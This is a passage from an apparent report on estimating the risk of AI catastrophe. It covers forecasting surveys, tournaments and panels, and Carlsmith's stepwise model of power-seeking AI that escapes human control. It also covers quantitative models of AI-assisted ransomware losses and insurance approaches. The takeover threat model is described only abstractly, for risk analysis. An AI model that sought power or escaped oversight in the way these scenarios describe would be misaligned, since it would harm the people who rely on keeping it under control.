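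In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in places where false alarms had been more common, after controlling for the tornado's strength, the time of day and the number of people in its path. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. If false alarms cause the additional deaths, some warnings that save lives now also lead to deaths later.

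Surveys have disagreed. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to take shelter, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But the actual rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had experienced. Brooke Fisher Liu, Michael Egnoto and JungKyu Rhys Lim surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They also found no link between actual and perceived rates, and the actual rate did not predict whether people would take shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would protect themselves. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), by contrast, found that people who lived with more false alarms and missed tornadoes rated the warnings as less accurate and trusted the Weather Service less.

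Part of the disagreement arises because some of the evidence counts deaths and some relies on what people tell interviewers about their plans to take shelter. But it is hard to see how false alarms could make people complacent if they do not know how common those alarms are. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the statistics don't account for, such as how much notice people get or how sturdy their houses are. A cry-wolf effect on tornado deaths is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

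The hurricane evidence LeClerc reviews is also mixed. Residents sometimes cite earlier false alarms as a reason to stay home, but most people who evacuated for a storm that missed them say or show that they would leave again. About 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, and many had reasons other than distrust of the forecast, such as believing their house was safe.

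### How far this applies to one estimate of an unprecedented disaster

Players in the salting game lost trust because they watched forecasts miss night after night. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 offers no such feedback, so people cannot lose trust in it through repeated errors, as players did with the computer's advice, or gain trust through repeated successes. Shorter-range warnings about AI are closer to the experiments because their deadlines pass while people still remember the warnings.

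The effect of bad first impressions could carry over to AI, since many people will have heard other warnings of disaster before they hear one about AI. But the players who stayed suspicious had dealt with the same forecaster throughout. None of these experiments tested whether one forecaster's error lowers trust in another, which would have to happen for errors about Vietnam or Y2K to cause a backlash against AI warnings. The tornado studies didn't test this either, because all the warnings come from a single agency.

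The encouraging results on ranges also may not carry over to AI catastrophe estimates, where the uncertainty is of a different kind. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that quantified error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, whereas disagreement among experts never had a positive effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which combined 43 articles, only partly agreed. It found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09). Expert disagreement lowered it (*d* = −0.12), and so did technical uncertainty, the kind that error ranges express. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) found, in three studies with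 6,489 people, that people trusted and used information less when they learned that the evidence behind it was weak. Telling them that the quality of the evidence was uncertain had much the same effect.

Experts on AI disagree widely, and the evidence for any particular figure is thin. An honest account of an AI estimate would have to mention both, so it would probably lose more trust than an unemployment rate given as "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The size of the difference is unknown, because none of the experiments on ranges used one that ran from almost zero to almost certain.

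Older research on environmental health risks is closer in subject. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants in several American studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. A sceptical minority of that size could keep a public argument going for years, even if the average reader did not mind the range.

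A warning must also lead people to act, even when they trust it. In the salting game, when the chance of frost was just high enough to justify the expense, at 17% to 23%, players who saw the probability salted less often than players who saw only a temperature. Odds of one in five apparently looked too low to act on. LeClerc tested another wording with 294 students in a game that included a rare drop to 0°F. Instead of a 17% chance, some read that the odds were six times greater than on a typical winter night. He and Joslyn later reported that such comparisons made people take more precautions. Calculating the ordinary odds takes about a century of temperature records, and no such record exists for AI catastrophe.

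## Expert judgement: how estimates of AI catastrophe are made

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so most researchers who want a probability ask people for one. They interview individuals, survey a profession, run tournaments and panels and, since September 2026, query AI models. The answers range from well under 1% to 70%, partly because people disagree and partly because the figures describe different events with different deadlines.

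### Personal statements

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate specifies both an event and a deadline, which most such statements do not. Within days, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over a decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030.

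When an estimate is cited, the event it refers to can change, as can the date. Axios reported in September 2025 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute paper, cited that report as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Some other researchers leave out the time limit or the probability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% with no time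 limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". "Meaningful risk" is as open to misreading as the "serious possibility" that troubled Sherman Kent.

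The researchers whose estimates make the news know the systems well, but they are not a random sample, and a researcher who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 rarely gets coverage.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reduces that problem by asking everyone the same question. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. In the autumn of 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied.

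Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The third added a limit of 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the other two. The mean for the first version was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

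These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely by that route than overall, yet the median for loss of control was 10%, against 5% for AI advances in general. The 100-year limit did not change the median. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A policymaker can reasonably conclude that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but should not base decisions on the difference between 5% and 10%.

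Asking for percentages may raise people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction and got a median of 5%. It showed another group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that this result has appeared only once, and that somebody who meant 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers, which would be strange if 5% were a beginner's mistake. Her argument is reasonable for AI researchers, though nobody seems to have tested the odds version on them.

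Critics usually object that worried people are more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI alongside nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity. About 15% of those invited took part, which left room for bias. But only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate was still 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Enthusiasts therefore did not produce the headline figure, though the 85% who did not take part might still think differently.

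*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It put a nearly identical question to the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk, and their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London poll of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that most are not worried about an existential threat. Grace points out that the poll's response rate was 4%. The poll and the AI Impacts survey seem to conflict but are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on disaster and still name misinformation when asked what worries them.

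Grace concedes that her question combined extinction with "disempowerment", and some respondents' comments suggest that they were thinking of something short of extinction. Newspapers that report "a 5% chance of human extinction" are therefore overstating what the researchers said.

### The tournament of 2022

Surveys collect quick answers, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants from June to October 2022 to deliberate. The tournament, which Philip Tetlock helped to organise, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts, and the institute paid bonuses for arguments that persuaded others. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, it also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.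 The idea is that careful forecasters will converge on the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth as well.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters said 1% or less. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and that people with high estimates for AI tended to have high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. So a person's figure for AI partly reflects how dangerous they think the world is.

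Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The format may be partly to blame, since one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question by the time they came. The experts were also an unusual group, as about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end.

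The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the concerned group's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%. The definition required humanity to die out, or to collapse to fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Much of the disagreement came from broad views about how the world works, which no fact about AI was likely to settle soon.

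### The expert panel of 2026

The institute now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Their median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

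The panel also gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probability if progress is slow was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, it was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Conditional estimates like these are more useful than a single p(doom), because a reader who expects rapid progress can use the estimates for that scenario.

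Even careful forecasters can misreport their own results. For the panel's first report, experts predicted how other panellists would later judge events, but the institute presented their answers as probabilities of the events themselves. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard whose forecasters are AI models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with one model per family. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short justification. The dashboard reports the median, and the models make new forecasts every week, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population, with AI as the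 immediate cause, the first figures were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
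| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | 6% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | The same | 2100 | 12.3% |

The institute trusts the models because one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can only score questions whose answers are already known. The models also learned from what people have written about AI risk and can look up the panel's published figures, so their 6% is not a second opinion in the way a separate group of experts' estimate would be. The dashboard is useful mainly because its questions are the same every week, which makes a change in the answer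 easier to interpret.

### Multiplying the steps

In all these methods, people give one number for the whole catastrophe. Some people instead divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, as an engineer does with an event tree. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070, and each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

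| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, acts on its own and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that do not seek power in unintended ways than attractive versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
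| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Splitting the estimate into separate figures lets a critic say exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can cut the third figure from 40% to 4%, which lowers the overall estimate to about 0.5%.

The disadvantage is that small disagreements about each step compound. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, and six steps at 80% give about 26%. If Carlsmith had been 10 percentage points more pessimistic about each of the first five steps, his answer would have been 12%, and if he had been 10 points more optimistic, just under 2%. Few people can tell whether they are 55% or 65% confident in such a claim. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

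Splitting a claim into steps can push the estimate down, usually because people forget to assume the earlier steps when estimating the later ones. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that linked uncertainties can make a product of guessed probabilities misleading. In a hypothetical case, AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. The overall chance of any single step is then 60%, and multiplying six of these gives 5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9 to the sixth power and 0.3 to the sixth power, which is 27%. If the first few steps happen, AI is more likely to be hard to control, so the estimates for the later steps should be higher.

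Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps has misled good forecasters. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds of clearing each, and arrived at about a 2% chance of success. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears the first three hurdles is stronger than people thought, so even odds at the fourth were too low.

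There are two more reasons to expect a low answer from multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps. People avoid saying 99%, even when a step is nearly certain, and each 90% given instead lowers the final estimate by about a tenth. The list also describes only one route to the disaster, and there may be others.

But a single guess can be too high, because a vivid story can inflate it, as it did when the AI researchers gave a higher probability to a narrower event. Splitting an outcome into steps tends to lower its estimated probability, so it raises the estimate of catastrophe when the steps lead to safety. Suppose survival requires that researchers find a method of controlling advanced AI, that its inventors use the method, that their rivals use it too, that governments enforce it, that nobody steals an uncontrolled system and that the method keeps working as AI improves. If each has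 an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. Anyone who multiplies towards catastrophe should also try multiplying towards safety. If the two answers are far apart, neither deserves much confidence.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament included questions with early deadlines so that people could check the forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that nearly everyone had underestimated AI.

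| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were also wrong, but they had given each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios would favour that view by about 65 to 1, but a fair figure is probably closer to the ratio for a single question.

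Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

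Short-range accuracy also did not help identify whose long-range estimates to believe, because the correlation between a participant's short-range score and their estimate of each long-range risk was close to zero. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a separate exercise in which three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have "extremely bad" results, and found that the group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly right. This shows that people worried about AI can forecast its progress accurately, but not that they do so better than optimists, because there was no equally well-informed group of optimists to compare them with.

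Forecasting a test score is a different skill from forecasting whether an advanced system would escape control. But the results bear indirectly on risk, because the 2026 panel thinks catastrophe is several times more likely if progress is rapid, and progress has been faster than the 2022 forecasters expected. Superforecasters whose low estimates depended on slow progress therefore have a reason to raise them.

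### The case against using these numbers

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all of these figures. They start from the principle that a state owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom. A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

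A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does. Statisticians call the set of cases a reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but none of these provides evidence about whether engineers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

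A forecaster without past cases to go on can use a theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, can relate their size to their frequency, and can calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no comparable theory exists. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) acknowledged that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about what happens when AI systems design better AI systems.

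The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record, but it may not reveal that someone overestimates very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and another is identical except that they never go below 1%. The second will overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably distinguish the two using the Brier score, and about 100 million using the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% probability to an event that happens, so uncertain forecasters have a reason to err on the high side.

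They go too far in concluding that nobody can detect exaggerated tail risks. The trillion comes from mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones, and someone who asked only about rare events could detect the exaggeration quickly. If the cautious forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events, they would expect about three to happen, and at 1% each the chance of seeing none is only about 5%. Such a test would show whether a person exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not whether they are right about AI, so the objection about reference classes still holds.

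Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the forecasters of bias, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also doubt that officials understand the results. Experts put a number on a vague fear, and officials then treat the number as a general level of worry. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

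Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and then for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies should be helpful "even if the risk is negligible" and that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. These are also claims about the future, but nobody can score them for accuracy. Hickman also argues that an event's uniqueness is no reason to refuse to forecast it. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but officials must still judge whether the next crisis could lead to their use again.

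She thinks the most useful thing about a probability is how it changes. In her example, one person puts AI extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second thinks it has an 80% chance, and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. They disagree mainly about what to expect in the next few years, and they can settle that by seeing what happens.

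The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of coming to believe in a one-in-a-thousand risk alone adds one in 100,000 to today's estimate, ten times the total this person claims. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only "negligible".

Her real-world example is less convincing. In December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on the 24th, though some commentators had said it would not. But these forecasters had evidence of troops gathering at a border, and the answer came within weeks.

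Hickman is right that a government cannot avoid betting on the future. Grace makes the same point about her survey, while admitting that nobody should treat its figures as reliable forecasts. But that does not mean a 5% median can justify a costly law. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing on this point, because the people who would pay for the law can ask where the 5% came from, and it is the middle of a wide spread of guesses. A confident forecast that the risk is negligible also needs justification, and it has no better foundation.

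The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hickman thinks the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues, whose panel collects such forecasts.

### What a quiet decade would show

If you think the risk of AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.3% per decade, and a decade passes without one, your confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to 47%. A decade without catastrophe has a 90% chance under the first estimate and a 99.7% chance under the second, and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.997) is about 0.47.

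The figure would fall to 42% after three decades without a catastrophe, to 26% after a century, and below 5% only after nearly 300 years. The absence of a catastrophe therefore rarely refutes an estimate of this kind. If none has happened by 2036, sceptics will be wrong to say that the 10% warnings have failed, and anyone who says the warnings were sound because nobody has disproved them will also be wrong.

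High figures with short deadlines are easier to test. If you gave equal weight to Williams's 70% within three years and to the 0.3% per decade, three years without a catastrophe would cut your belief in his figure from 50% to 23%. That holds only if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down, as his figure assumed. If they do act, those three years would not test his forecast, just as repairs made the warnings about the year 2000 hard to judge.

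Estimates of catastrophe can be tested sooner against earlier and smaller events, as reactor risk estimates were against accident precursors. Suppose the power grid survives the period that Hickman's two people had in mind. The worried one had given that a 20% chance and the other 99%, so an observer who had believed them equally should now give the worried one's view a probability of only 17%. Good questions of this kind are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. The superforecasters judged that the questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

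The 2026 panel answered one such question, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Each group thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Its happening could not settle which group to believe about the larger disaster, because both groups already expect the smaller event.

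## Engineering models: calculating AI risk step by step

Carlsmith multiplied six broad guesses about the future of AI. Other researchers begin with one harm, such as a type of cyberattack, and divide it into steps small enough to compare with evidence. SaferAI, a non-profit research group, published the most detailed attempt in three connected papers in December 2025.

AI companies usually judge danger by testing what a new model can do and adding safeguards if its score crosses a line. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object to this in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, arguing that a test score is only an input to a risk estimate. A model may be good at finding flaws in software, but the damage also depends on how many criminals use it, how often they attack and how well their victims defend themselves.

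### From test scores to dollars

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts first choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, the team cut 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method to nine, mainly by asking which were common, plausible and likely to change with AI. The analysts then describe each scenario with four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They break down the chance of success further, much as engineers do with a fault tree.

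The third step is to estimate all of these as if attackers had no AI, using incident reports and industry surveys. An outside expert checks the result. To test this check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

Next the analysts choose tests whose tasks resemble the attackers' work, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They ask experts how likely the attackers would be to succeed at this stage if they had full access to an AI that could do every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between them. They then discuss their answers and revise them. Because the experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, analysts can later use a new AI system's test score to look up an estimate without consulting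 them again.

In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a spread of possible losses. The experts estimate each stage assuming the previous one has succeeded, so the method avoids the most common mistake in multiplying probabilities, which is to treat the stages as independent.

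*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) works through nine scenarios. In one, criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. In the baseline, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4% of attempts succeed, which gives 128 successful attacks. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The total is about $102 million a year.

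The team compared their baseline with outside figures. If everyone they believed to be in this business earned as much as their hypothetical criminals, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. A company that traces such payments counted $813 million for 2024. The baseline is therefore plausible, although published estimates of the average ransom paid by companies of all sizes ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million.

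With the best AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of simulated yearly losses ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The most common result was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline sum. The range is wide partly because the model multiplies four uncertain quantities, so their errors compound.

AI systems also supplied the estimates behind that range. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part, and the ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each of them in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team relied entirely on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five invented specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and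 the human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses, in some cases more than ten times larger.

In two scenarios, access to AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues say this happened because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and because the experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the largest losses. The narrower ranges are a fault in the method.

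Other simplifications bias the estimates in opposite directions. The models assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI and that defenders do not react, which makes the estimated losses too high. They also handle rare, enormous losses badly, which makes the estimates too low. The panel that reviewed the 1975 reactor study had the same trouble deciding whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and think the comparisons between scenarios are more useful. Yet they also hope such models will help regulators set limits on risk, which would require the numbers.

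### Failures that nobody can list

Twenty-two specialists met in 2026 to discuss what such models still cannot do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so part of the paper criticizes their own method.

They mainly object that reactor-style methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. A reactor has a known set of pumps and valves, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Engineers normally add an allowance to a fault tree for unlisted causes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which treats every unlisted path to failure as impossible.

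The reactor engineers' list was also incomplete, since they gave too little weight to fires, but they knew what the machine was for and what a core melt would look like. Some participants in the workshop concluded that many AI risk models produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

Another difficulty, similar to common-cause failure, is that an AI system good at one part of an attack is probably good at the others, so the probabilities rise together. A risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be linked this way, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most modellers assume the quantities are independent because they lack the data to do otherwise. Adding detail may only make a result look more accurate than it is.

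The models are also hard to test because the disasters have not happened, and as Jackson and colleagues note, modellers cannot wait for the events they are trying to prevent. Data on smaller incidents would help, but the main public records of software flaws usually omit whether AI helped find or exploit them. Modellers are also losing their baseline, because as criminals use AI for ordinary work, nobody will be able to observe how much damage they would have done without it.

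The workshop made modest suggestions. Several groups could model the same danger separately, and they might agree on which safeguard would help most even if their totals differed widely. Researchers could also check a single step with a controlled trial, for example by comparing how well novices do when given access to an AI system with how well others do without it. Participants disagreed about using AI systems as experts, partly because the systems would be helping to estimate their own danger.

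Cybercrime is the easy case for this method because it has victims, prices and a history. SaferAI measures harm in dollars in all nine of its scenarios. Loss of control over an advanced AI system has no past rate to start from, and researchers have no agreed list of the steps involved. The method is therefore little help so far in estimating the risk of the disasters that p(doom) refers to.

### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

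If no one can list the possible disasters in advance, one response is to imagine them systematically. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios, which moves events from the last group into the second, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The two teams would work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is.

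Insurers calculate the expected yearly loss from storms by multiplying how often storms occur by their average cost, and the same method can be applied to AI. In a hypothetical case, past AI incidents have cost $50 million a year. Scenario writers describe a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and underwriters estimate that it has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year. That adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss, four times the yearly cost of past incidents. At 1 in 100,000, the disaster would add only $1 million, and officials could focus on other risks. Both probabilities would be subjective, and disasters that nobody had imagined would still add nothing to the total.

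The US government already runs something similar for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Treasury publishes one imaginary attack a year and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers in the market have had to answer since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists destroy several data centres in Virginia and disable a large cloud-computing company. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the total came to more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. The paper proposes a version for AI.

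They argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears, because it gives the least plausible disasters less weight. The terrorism exercise does not support this. As they describe it, the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. A similar exercise for AI would improve estimates of damage but not of the probability of a catastrophe, which is the most disputed number. Insurers also could not provide useful estimates for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

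Insurers are also wary of the milder cases. The economics site EconoFact reports that they often doubt they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on incidents. Allen (2026) wants the government to help build an insurance market, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

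A working market would do more than pay claims. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers act as private regulators because they profit when their customers have fewer accidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but take their money if a specified disaster occurs. The price of such a bond would imply a rough forecast. If investors accepted an extra 3% a year for the risk of losing everything, they would be estimating the yearly chance of the disaster at no more than about 3%, and they would lose money if they were wrong.

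### Who asks for the numbers

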